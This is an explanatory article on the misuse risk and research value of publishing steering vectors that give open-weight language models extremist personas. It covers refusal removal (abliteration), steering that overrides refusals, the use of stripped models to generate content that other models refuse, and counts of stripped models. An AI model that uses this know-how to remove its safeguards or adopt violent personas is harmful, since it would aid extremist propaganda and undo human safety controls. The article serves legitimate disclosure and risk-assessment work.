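# Publishing model directions that produce extremist personas: misuse risk, research value and disclosure

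## What steering directions, persona datasets and refusal removal are

A steering direction is a list of numbers that changes how a language model writes. Adding it to the model's internal state while the model composes a reply strengthens a particular behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour. Researchers have found directions for flattery, humour, politeness and malice, and others that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. They use these directions to detect and suppress bad behaviour, but the same directions can also produce it on demand.

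Suppose a safety researcher has found a direction that makes a freely downloadable model talk like a violent extremist. The experiments are finished and the paper is due. Colleagues will want the numbers, to check the result and perhaps to build a detector from them. Anyone else who takes them gets a model that praises attacks. The researcher, or whoever reviews the release, has to settle what goes online, and that depends a good deal on what kind of object the direction is. (An extremist persona, throughout, is a character the model plays that endorses an ideology justifying violence or hatred against a group.)

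### Open weights and activations

A language model consists of billions of numerical parameters, called weights, and a program that runs them. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can only send text and receive text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Steering requires an open-weight model or insider access, because the user has to change the model's internal computation while it runs.

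An activation is the list of numbers a model computes internally as it processes a piece of text. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies two fairly small models whose activations each have between 3,500 and 4,100 entries. The models compute a new activation for every fragment of a word at each of about thirty successive stages. A single entry seldom means much to a human reader, but certain combinations of entries do. Researchers call such a combination a direction.

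Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing averages. They run the model under two contrasting conditions, such as playing a cruel character and playing a kind one, record its activations, and subtract the average activations in one condition from those in the other. If both conditions use the same questions, whatever the two sets of replies share, such as topic and grammar, largely cancels, leaving the difference in character. *Persona vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, introduced the term "persona vector" for a direction found this way for a character trait. It also automated the method, which now starts from a plain description of the trait.

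In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note that the field uses "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Their working definition is a behavioural disposition specified by a written description and a scoring rubric. They also tested whether any sufficiently hard push might make a model behave strangely. They pushed the model by the same amount in random directions and in directions computed after shuffling the "cruel" and "kind" labels. Both had little effect, while the real vectors moved the trait scores three to ten times as far.

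### A worked example in two dimensions

In this invented example, a model's activation has only two entries. Its activations average (4, 3) when it plays the cruel character and (1, −1) when it plays the kind one. The difference is (3, 4), a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the persona vector for cruelty, v = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length one.

Now the model is about to write a new reply, and its activation is (2, 1). The dot product of this activation with the direction estimates how cruel the reply will be. It is the product of the first entries plus the product of the second entries, which is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. On the same scale, the cruel average scores 4.8 and the kind average −0.2, so the reply's score is slightly closer to the kind average.

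Adding v three times makes the reply crueller. The activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises to 5.0, slightly above the cruel average. Subtracting the same amount instead makes the reply kinder.

| | Activation | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| Average, cruel character | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Average, kind character | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| New reply, untouched | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| New reply, plus 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 |
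| New reply, minus 3v | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.0 |

A monitor that flags cruel replies computes the dot product of the model's activations with the cruelty direction, a safeguard subtracts the direction from the activations, and someone who wants a cruel model adds it. All three need the same pair of numbers, (0.6, 0.8), so a researcher who shares it for one use also makes the others possible.

Real vectors behave much like this. Zhong and Li separately extracted a direction for each trait in four pairs of opposites, including hostile and patient, and found that the two directions in a pair had roughly mirror-image effects on the tone of the replies. In *SYNC*, a method for steering several traits at once, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) used some vectors that had been trained to work with either sign. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) states in its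 ethics statement that reversing the sign of its own safety direction may make a model less safe.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 275 roles in three open-weight models, then defined an axis as the difference between each model's ordinary helpful manner and the average of the roles. A model's position on this axis shows how far it has drifted from its usual character, and the axis can also be used to steer the model. When a prompt told one model to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, the model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When steered towards its ordinary character, it suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators instead. Steering the other way made role-playing prompts of this kind only slightly more successful at producing harmful answers, because they already succeeded most of the time.

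The toy example is too simple in two respects. First, strong steering can damage the text. In one of Zhong and Li's experiments, more than half of a steered model's replies to harmful requests were what they call degenerate, meaning incoherent or broken. Second, what a direction represents can change with the persona the model adopts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained a direction to predict which tasks a model would choose. The direction scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model was in its ordinary character, but the order reversed when a prompt made the model play an evil character. A detector that works on one persona may therefore give wrong results on another, which weakens the case for releasing a vector for use as a detector unless someone has tested it on several personas.

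### Refusing less and turning hostile

Abliteration alters a model's weights so that it can no longer represent the direction that leads it to refuse. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, by abliteration or any other method. The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though these directions share a substantial component.

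Removing a model's refusals and steering it into a hostile persona have different effects, though people often conflate them. A model with its refusals removed will probably write a racist pamphlet if asked, in the same obliging tone it would use for a cover letter, but it still answers a question about the weather normally. A model steered into a hostile persona responds with contempt even to a question about a lost wallet, and it may still refuse to explain how to build a weapon.

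Experiments have separated compliance with harmful requests from malice. Gilg and colleagues found that steering along their preference direction could override refusals of harmful requests, yet in the model's ordinary character the same steering did not measurably raise its scores for evil. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) added an "evil" vector to a safety-trained model. The model took on a malicious character, but some refusals remained in the reasoning it writes before it answers.

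A persona direction can affect refusal even when it is separate from the refusal direction. Zhong and Li measured the angle between a refusal direction and the direction for a compliant persona, a character that goes along with requests. The cosines were −0.18 in one model and −0.28 in the other, so the directions were closer to perpendicular than to opposite, which would give the cosine of −1 expected if the persona simply cancelled refusal. Steering towards the compliant persona still cut one model's refusals from 97% of harmful requests to 2%, and removing the persona's component restored them almost to their original level. In the other model, refusals fell from 69% to 32%. Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate, determining whether a refusal the model has already computed appears in its output.

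The test used a compliant character rather than a hostile one, on two small models, so it does not show that an extremist persona would also weaken refusals. It does show that researchers cannot assume refusals would stay intact. Before claiming that a persona vector leaves a model's safeguards unchanged, a researcher needs to count refusals with and without the vector and read the replies, because a garbled reply neither refuses nor helps.

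The character a model plays also affects how often it gives harmful answers, apart from how far that character is from the ordinary assistant. Lu and colleagues had models play various roles and then asked them harmful questions. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the model's usual manner, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

### Five things a researcher can publish

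"Releasing the direction" can mean several different acts, and the recipient ends up with something different in each case.

1. A finding. The paper reports that a direction exists in a certain model and describes what happened when the researcher used it. The reader learns that the thing is possible.
2. A method with code. The reader gets a program that turns a description of a character into a direction, for characters and models the researcher may never have considered.
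3. A vector. The reader gets the numbers themselves, and still has to run the model and intervene in its computation.
4. A persona dataset, meaning a collection of prompts or dialogues used to draw out, measure or train a persona. It contains text and no model-specific numbers, so it can serve for many models.
5. A ready-to-run altered model. The change is already in the weights, and the reader only has to start a conversation.

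These distinctions are not strict. A vector is less tied to one model than the list suggests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors taken from early in a model's training still steered the finished chat version, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes taking a direction from one model and adding it to another. Code and a dataset together can also be enough to produce a vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues withheld their harmful vectors but published their code and full sets of prompts, including those for "evil", so anyone able to run the code would mostly just need more time. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, promised to release only the benign part of their materials.

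Persona datasets are the hardest of the five to judge by reading them. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues assembled 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, each harmless and not enough to identify him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them took on a Hitler persona and behaved badly across a broad range of subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat got a milder effect with defensible questions and answers about economics that had a left or right slant, which also shifted a model's views on criminal justice and the environment. Both datasets would pass a line-by-line review for offensive content. Conversely, a dataset full of vile text may be meant for testing a detector. Someone has to train or prompt a model with a persona dataset to know what it does.

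The two kinds of technique can also support each other. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed short stories with malicious characters as examples, leading commercial models routinely refused to write them, so the team drafted the stories with a model whose refusal behavior had been removed and edited them by hand.

### From "evil" to extremist

Most of this research studies generic bad traits rather than particular ideologies. Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits, including evil. Wicaksana and colleagues used seven, including power-seeking and resistance to correction, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* tested steering for a single "unsafe" persona. The broader surveys are also mostly generic. Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits drawn from clinical work, teaching, office-style tasks and general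 personality, none of them a political or religious ideology. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours in categories such as personality traits, misalignment and public figures. Lu and colleagues' 275 roles include a zealot with no specified cause, which ranked among the roles least like the ordinary assistant in two of their three models.

Most work on ideology uses other methods. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a steering direction for an ideology. It reports shifting models' political leanings in several languages by altering their internal activations, but the leanings are ordinary left, right, libertarian and authoritarian ones. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) goes as far as "radical" and "hardline" characters, but it sets them up with a written paragraph and no internal steering,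 while the Hitler persona came from training.

So a claim about steering directions for a jihadist or neo-Nazi persona is partly an inference from related results, though there are decent grounds for it. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found about one extremist document in every 2,000 it sampled from training data. The estimate is rough because the sample contained so few extremist documents, but at that rate a collection of a billion documents would contain half a million. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the "evil" direction forms within the first fraction of a percent of a model's training and persists through all later training. They attribute this to how common and how simple such characters are online.

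In the same study, the researchers sorted the evil replies behind their vectors into a psychologist's four categories of motive: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for pleasure, and harm justified by moral conviction. Moral conviction, the motive that defines a violent extremist, was rare. Harm as a means to an end predominated, though its share depended on how the researchers elicited the evil character. Vectors from different kinds of prompt all made the model more evil, but they pointed in noticeably different directions (cosines below 0.5). An "evil" vector therefore mostly captures a schemer or a sadist, and measurements made with it may reveal little about extremists who act from moral conviction.

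An extremist persona also combines a grievance, a doctrine, loyalty to some people and hatred of others, and such combinations are hard to steer. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairings of 19 general traits and found that two traits that respond well to steering separately can both collapse when steered together. A single vector for a whole role, like those Lu and colleagues computed, does not have to combine traits in this way, so the difficulty does not guarantee safety. A competent researcher could probably find a direction for a named violent ideology in an open-weight model. We cannot tell from experiments on cartoonish villains how well the resulting character would argue or whether it would stay coherent over a long conversation.

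## Working out what a release adds to existing means

The marginal risk of publishing a direction for a violent ideology is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a competent researcher could find the direction without help, not everything people later do with the published one can be attributed to the release, because some of them would have got the same character out of a model anyway, with a prompt or by computing the direction themselves. The marginal risk can therefore be close to zero even when the character is vile.

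### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out a six-part test of added risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting it from threat modelling in computer security. An assessor identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then gives evidence that the release adds to that risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these points and found six of the studies incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had raised the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not call them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly criticises current practice because most evaluations still do not systematically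 compare a model with what people already have.

The test can give very different results for equally open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security holes, because attackers have long had automated tools and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had made such fakes possible for years, but people without any skill can make them with an image model that someone has already fine-tuned for the purpose.

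For a persona vector the procedure comes down to four steps.

1. Name the misuse. "Spreading extremism" is too vague to compare with anything. "One person with a home computer runs a chatbot that urges members of a forum towards violence" is specific enough.
2. List the substitutes that this person could turn to today.
3. Compare the cost and skill that each one demands with the cost and skill of using the vector.
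4. Estimate the remainder, and write down what the estimate assumes.

A reviewer choosing between an open release and a gated one should compare those two, rather than comparing either with no release, and consider how well the gate would restrict access. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not account for the benefits of a release and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

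### The remainder as a product

Suppose that N people would try to get a certain behaviour out of a model. Without the release a fraction p₀ of them succeed, and with it a fraction p₁. Someone who has the behaviour goes on to cause harm with probability h₁. Someone who lacks it does so with probability h₀, which is above zero because some people would cause harm without any chatbot. If the harm has size S, the expected total is N × [p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀] × S. Subtracting the total without the release from the total with it leaves:

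**added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (h₁ − h₀) × S**

In words, this is the number of people who would try, times the rise in their chance of getting the behaviour, times the rise in the chance of harm once they have it, times the size of the harm. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. Errors also multiply, so a reviewer who overestimates two factors tenfold each will overestimate the product a hundredfold.

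The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 1,000 people try to make an open-weight model speak as a recruiter for a violent movement. Existing means let 90% of them succeed, and a published vector would raise that to 92%. Of the people who have such a chatbot, 3 in 10,000 commit a serious assault, compared with 1 in 10,000 of those who don't. If one assault counts as one unit of harm, the vector adds 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.0002 × 1 = 0.004 assaults a year, or one every 250 years.

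A reviewer who forgot the substitutes would set p₀ to zero and get 1,000 × 0.92 × 0.0002 × 1 = 0.184 assaults a year, which is 46 times as many. The estimate therefore depends heavily on p₀. Experiments with language models are most useful for estimating this quantity, and they reveal very little about how many people would try or what those people would do next.

### What someone could use instead

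Four substitutes are worth checking, and some of them are easier to use than a bare vector.

| Substitute | What the user needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | A few sentences of text | The model may refuse, or drop the character later |
| Further training | Example texts, suitable hardware, some programming | More work, and a separate effort for each model |
| Existing stripped model | A download | It has no extremist character of its own |
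| Recomputed vector | Published code and prompts, suitable hardware | Time, and the skill to run research code |

Of the existing means, a prompt that simply tells the model to adopt the persona takes the least effort. Bas and Novak (2025) compared this with steering in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). They tested both methods on the same small open-weight model and had another AI model score the replies from 0 to 100.

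| | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned traits, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |
| Coherence across all behaviours | 49.3 | about 88 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for dispositions and much worse for identities. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a tendency but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of a scientist's life or the vocabulary of a pirate. An extremist persona needs both. Its hostility resembles the misaligned traits, for which the methods did equally well, but its doctrine, heroes and jargon are closer to the social types, for which prompting worked much better. However, the scoring favours prompting because Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data, so a prompt that a model often refused could still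 get a high average. This may matter much more for terrorist personas than for pirates.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, wrote short descriptions of eight political personas, from far left to far right, and had four small models reply in character to 180 threads from an online debating forum. He found no refusals in 11,520 replies. The description mattered more than the choice of model, which accounted for no more than about 5% of the variation in how well the replies matched the persona's manner or its ideology. When the task was to rebut another user, replies from an aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona were rated extreme 94% to 97% of the time across the four models. For a far-right persona with a gentler, analytical manner, the range was 37% to 67%, so the choice of model made some difference there.

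This suggests that producing a persona depends mostly on writing a good description, which anyone can do. But Olejnik's personas were partisans in a debate who did not have to justify killing anyone, and a model that will argue for closed borders may still refuse to praise a massacre. The replies were also only about 300 characters long, and the AI judge that scored them was one of the four models under test. No human raters checked its scores. The absence of refusals shows that far-right and far-left personas are easy to prompt, but not how much harder it is to prompt violent ones.

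Steering may also catch up with prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every word. They trained a steering method to imitate the uneven pattern. It beat older steering methods and compared favourably with prompts on a test of personas. But the method learns from replies produced by a prompt, so someone had to get the character by prompting first. The standard way of computing a persona vector has the same requirement, so anyone who publishes such a vector has already shown that a prompt works on that model, at least some of the time.

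A vector can add a real advantage even when prompting already produces a persona some of the time. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed their "evil" vectors, they kept only replies that were both coherent and in character. With one kind of prompt, only 14% of the pairs of replies passed, compared with 72% for the best kind. The vector from the less reliable prompt still steered the model about three-quarters as strongly as the vector from the best one. A prompt that usually fails can therefore yield a vector that steers the model consistently, which is more useful for characters that models tend to refuse.

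Further training is harder than prompting but more dependable. According to a summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers have repeatedly used it to undo the safety training of open-weight models, in one older case at a computing cost of under $200. Further training can also give a model a persona, as training on the 90 harmless-looking facts about Hitler did.

Stripping a model of its refusals removes the main obstacle to getting hateful text from it, though the user still has to ask. Hosting sites already offer many such models. For someone who cannot program, a stripped model with a role-play prompt is probably the closest equivalent to a persona vector, and it is considerably easier to use.

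The last substitute is to compute the vector again. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single data-centre graphics processor, which a student could use through a university cluster or rent on a modest budget. The recomputed vector does not have to match the published one closely. Replacing the AI judge that selected the replies barely changed the vectors (cosines of at least 0.93 for the same trait). Vectors from very early in the model's training pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine of about 0.3, but still steered the model. Publishing the method while withholding the exact numbers therefore gives little protection against someone who can run the code.

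A bare vector therefore makes the difference only for a narrow group of people who can apply one but could not, or would not bother to, compute it. Such people exist. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers took role vectors from earlier work and found that they reduced sycophancy in models about as well as a vector built for that purpose. The researchers could compute new vectors, and did compute some for comparison, but they reused the old ones because they were available, for a purpose unrelated to the original one. People with worse aims may do the same.

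### Is the persona already in the model?

Beyond listing substitutes, defenders of publication commonly argue that the model already contains the extremist persona, which it learned from its training data, so a vector merely points to something the developer has already released. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this argument.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the "evil" direction in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published snapshots from many points during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They tested 17 snapshots and found the direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may form even sooner, but the method did not work on the earliest snapshots because they could not write well enough. Directions extracted this early still steered the finished model, although a later stage of training, in which the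 model learns from people's preferences between answers, weakened their effect.

The effect was real, but modest on average and very uneven. Without steering, the pretrained model's texts averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil. One vector raised the score by 6.7, 11.2 or 21.5 points, depending on the kind of text the model had to continue. The standard deviations were 22.7, 26.5 and 31.2, all larger than the gains. The three gains average about 13 points, a rise that could occur if one text in seven scored 90 and the rest hardly changed, and the large spread fits that pattern. Someone who wanted a reliably evil model would have been disappointed most of the time, but someone who needed only a few vicious paragraphs could have generated many and kept the worst.

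Steering probably also reduced coherence somewhat. The steered texts averaged 65.7 out of 100, and the vectors that raised evil most on average produced the least coherent texts, at 56.0. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that steering largely preserves text quality, but they give no coherence score for unsteered texts, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Not every result carried over to Apertus, the second model tested. "Evil" vectors extracted from it before roughly the last eighth of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model. A direction can evidently form early and still be of little use for steering the released model, unless someone extracts it again from a later checkpoint.

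The second study, *Beyond the pale*, published in August 2026, examines what such a model would have seen in training. Two researchers sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of training text, and had AI models flag possible extremism. An expert then read 30 of the flagged documents. Ten contained extremist narratives, two of them with explicit calls for violence, and another six were hate speech without such narratives. The rest were news reports, heated politics or texts that the expert could not place. This suggests that about half of the flagged documents were extremist or hateful, or roughly 100 in the whole sample, which gives the rate of one in 2,000.

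That figure is a lower bound, because nobody checked the documents that the models did not flag. It also includes hate speech. Excluding that would lower it to about one in 3,000, an estimate based on only ten texts. Dolma contains about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so even if the original figure were ten times too high, the dataset would still include some 250,000 extremist or hateful documents. Training on data of this kind almost certainly exposes a model to a lot of extremist writing.

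Models may not have trained on a lot of every kind of extremist text. Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, perhaps because platforms have strong legal reasons to remove material from banned terrorist organisations before anyone can collect it. The two studies also describe different data. OLMo-3 trained on about 6 trillion word fragments, twice as many as Dolma holds, so no one has traced a particular persona direction back to a known quantity of extremist text.

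The marginal risk of releasing a persona vector depends on how much trouble people must take to reach the persona without it. The persona's presence in the model shows only that a vector for it could exist. Removing a model's refusals also adds no knowledge to the model, yet it plainly changes what an unskilled user can get. If "it was already in there" were enough to make a release harmless, the same reasoning would excuse publishing models with their refusals removed, and few people who use the argument about vectors would accept that.

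The defence is also weaker when a vector is hard to find. In OLMo-3, the simple, common trait of evil appeared almost at once, while humour, which takes more skill with language, had barely become steerable by the end of pretraining. A persona with a detailed doctrine may be more like humour than evil in this respect. If so, fewer people could extract a good vector for it by themselves, and publishing one that works would add more than publishing another "evil" vector. If a researcher reports that the extraction took months of skilled work, that is a reason to withhold the vector.

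For a generic "evil" vector, the argument from substitutes is strong because the persona is common, the method is public, and a prompt works about as well. For a vector that makes a model speak convincingly as a member of a named violent movement, the argument needs to be tested before release. A researcher can try the prompt, the stripped model and a freshly computed vector on the same questions and count how often each produces the character. p₁ − p₀ is small if these substitutes nearly match the vector to be released, but not if they mostly fail, even if the model was trained on a lot of extremist text.

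### What could make the remainder larger

Someone who hopes to influence another person over weeks needs a chatbot that stays in character, and prompted personas tend to fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, some of them villains, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their usual manner. At first they were more willing to answer harmful questions in character than out of it, but they refused more of them as the conversation went on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier study that found drift within eight rounds, possibly because the opening instruction has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

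A steering vector should resist this drift, since the user can reapply it at every word and the length of the conversation does not dilute it. That is a guess from how the method works, as neither study tested vectors. The steered texts of Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran to at most 64 word fragments, or about 50 words. Prompted characters may also drift less than the headline results suggest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters lasted better when the conversation was about the character than when users wanted help with ordinary tasks, and a recruiter would mostly talk about the cause. Further training is a substitute for a vector here too. *Point of Order* (2025) compared how recognisable each speaker was early and late in simulated civic meetings. The average change was 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons.

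If vectors do prove steadier, the consequences could be larger than those of easier access. In the invented example, 900 people a year get the character by existing means. Suppose they all switch to the vector, and the steadier character raises their chance of committing an assault from 3 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. That adds 900 × 0.0001 = 0.09 assaults a year, more than 20 times the 0.004 from easier access. A reviewer who tests only single replies would miss the difference in steadiness, so any comparison of a vector with its substitutes should include a long conversation.

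Automation is a weaker objection to releasing a vector, because operators can already automate propaganda without one. One operator with hundreds of automated accounts can do far more than one person typing, but Olejnik's system wrote and graded replies without human help, on consumer hardware, using only prompts. When the models had to rebut someone, the share of extreme replies rose from between 42% and 64%, depending on the model, to between 69% and 85%. The objection applies more to releasing code that computes vectors, because that code automates the making of personas.

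The formula above assumes that the same N people would try with or without the release, but a ready-to-run model with a friendly interface may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. For them, the right comparison is with doing nothing. If such a model brought in 500 newcomers in the invented example and 95% of them got the character, it would add 500 × 0.95 × 0.0002 = 0.095 assaults a year, about 24 times as much as the bare vector. Fake sexual images spread in a similar way: older tools could already make them, but the harm spread because newer tools were easier to use. The parallel is imperfect because typing a role-play prompt takes no practice, unlike editing a photograph convincingly. Easy-to-use packaging should matter most for personas that ordinary models refuse to play, and less where a stripped model already plays the persona.

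A long series of small releases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the outset, even if each release looks acceptable next to the one before. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and proposes setting a tolerable level of risk beforehand and measuring against that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the concern for open-weight models in particular.

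Repeated releases of vectors for the same persona and model soon add little harm by raising the chance of success, because that chance cannot exceed 100%. In the example it starts at 90%, so all future vectors together could add at most 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.0002 = 0.02 assaults a year in this way. The number of people who try has no such limit. Ten modest releases, each covering a new language, ideology or popular model and drawing in 50 newcomers, would together do as much harm as the packaged model that drew in 500, though none would look alarming on its own.

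What a release adds can change after publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that better reasoning makes misuse more practical and that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards further, so a comparison made on the day of release is not final. It proposes agreeing beforehand on events that trigger a new evaluation. For persona vectors, such an event might be the release of a much more capable open-weight model on which the published method still works. A reviewer can also record two comparisons for every release, one with the means available that day and one with those available on a fixed earlier date. The second shows the total increase since that date, which keeps growing even when the first comparison stays near zero.

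## What followed the publication of refusal removal

Anyone deciding whether to publish a persona vector has to predict what other people will do with it. Refusal removal offers a rare chance to check such a prediction. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in 13 open-weight chat models to a single direction and published a method for removing it. They also wrote down what they expected others to do with the method, and more than two years have passed since then.

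### The 2024 forecast

In their ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues accepted that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusal from open-weight models, but they did not believe it substantially changed the risk of releasing such models.

This was an argument about marginal risk, since further training could already remove a model's refusals. For a model with 70 billion parameters, further training had cost under $200, and the new method cost less than $5 in computing. That difference would hardly matter to anyone determined. The saving in effort was larger, because the new method needed neither training nor a collection of harmful answers.

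Arditi and colleagues also warned in the statement that the risk of misuse, which they thought might be fairly low with the models of 2024, could soon become significant as models improved. They were therefore much less worried about the risk their method added than about open models in general.

### How many stripped models there are

In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on the site now outnumbered models whose refusals had been removed in other ways. By July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their refusals removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging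 Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

The whole site also grew, from about 700,000 models in June 2024, according to Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, to 2,669,509 at the end of February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). The dates do not match exactly, but on these figures abliterated models made up about 0.09% of the site in 2024 and 0.22% in 2026. Their share therefore grew about two and a half times while their number grew tenfold.

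Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of model. By September 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) had found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. The search terms included "roleplay", which also fits many models whose refusals nobody has removed. The journal published a two-page notice on the paper in January 2026. The figures here come from the original version, so the notice is worth reading before relying on them.

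Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing how models and training datasets derive from one another. They define an uncensored model as one without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. This definition includes ordinary base models, which have had only pretraining and so have no refusals to remove. Examples on the list are GPT-Neo, a family of early base models, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the list's most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads.

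This badly distorts the download figures. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are ordinary releases from their original developers, with about 73 million downloads between them. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, so these seven account for about 40%. The effect on the number of models is harder to work out, because a compressed copy of an ordinary base model would also count as uncensored.

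Compressed copies, which let a model run on a home computer, make up three-quarters of the list. Lin and colleagues attributed only 548 of the models directly to abliteration.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most useful count because it separates original models with refusal removed from compressed copies of them. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, most of which produced only one, while three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

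| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
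| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags that mark them as stripped | Over 6,500 |

The earliest count in the table is also the highest, so the differences between counts reflect different definitions more than growth in supply. Comparing counts from one source would better show how fast the supply is growing.

### What stripped models will answer

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger models were not systematically more compliant than smaller ones.

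The comparison covers only five models. One complied with 39% of the requests without any modification, while the other four averaged about 14%. The gap between modified and unmodified models is too wide for this to change the conclusion, but the 19.2% figure should not serve as a general estimate for unmodified models.

Lin and colleagues got similar results with a different set of models and 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. A sample of 12 abliterated models answered 68%, while the models they were made from answered 12.5%. Lin and colleagues detected refusals by searching for 227 stock phrases, so an evasive reply that used none of them would have counted as an answer.

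Models called "abliterated" vary considerably in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes two abliterated versions of the same model. In a standard test, the original complied with 14.5% of harmful requests, the researchers' own abliterated version with 55.5%, and one they found online with 82.5%.

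The study also illustrates a legitimate reason for removing refusals. Courts need accurate summaries of violent crimes, and the original model toned down 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% for the version with refusals removed.

Models stripped of refusal seem less likely to produce hateful content than to help with crime. In tests by Lin and colleagues, uncensored models answered 89% of requests for malicious software but 53% of requests involving hate, insults or violence. Sokhansanj likewise found that compliance rose least for requests for bias or stereotypes, and suggests that people who strip models may care less about such content. A typical stripped model is therefore less useful to someone who wants an extremist persona than average compliance rates suggest.

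### Side effects on unrelated decisions

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal left a model's abilities almost intact. On tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, the largest model in each of five families scored within 1.5 percentage points of its score before the removal. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness that covers subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. But tests of ability cannot detect a change in a model's inclinations.

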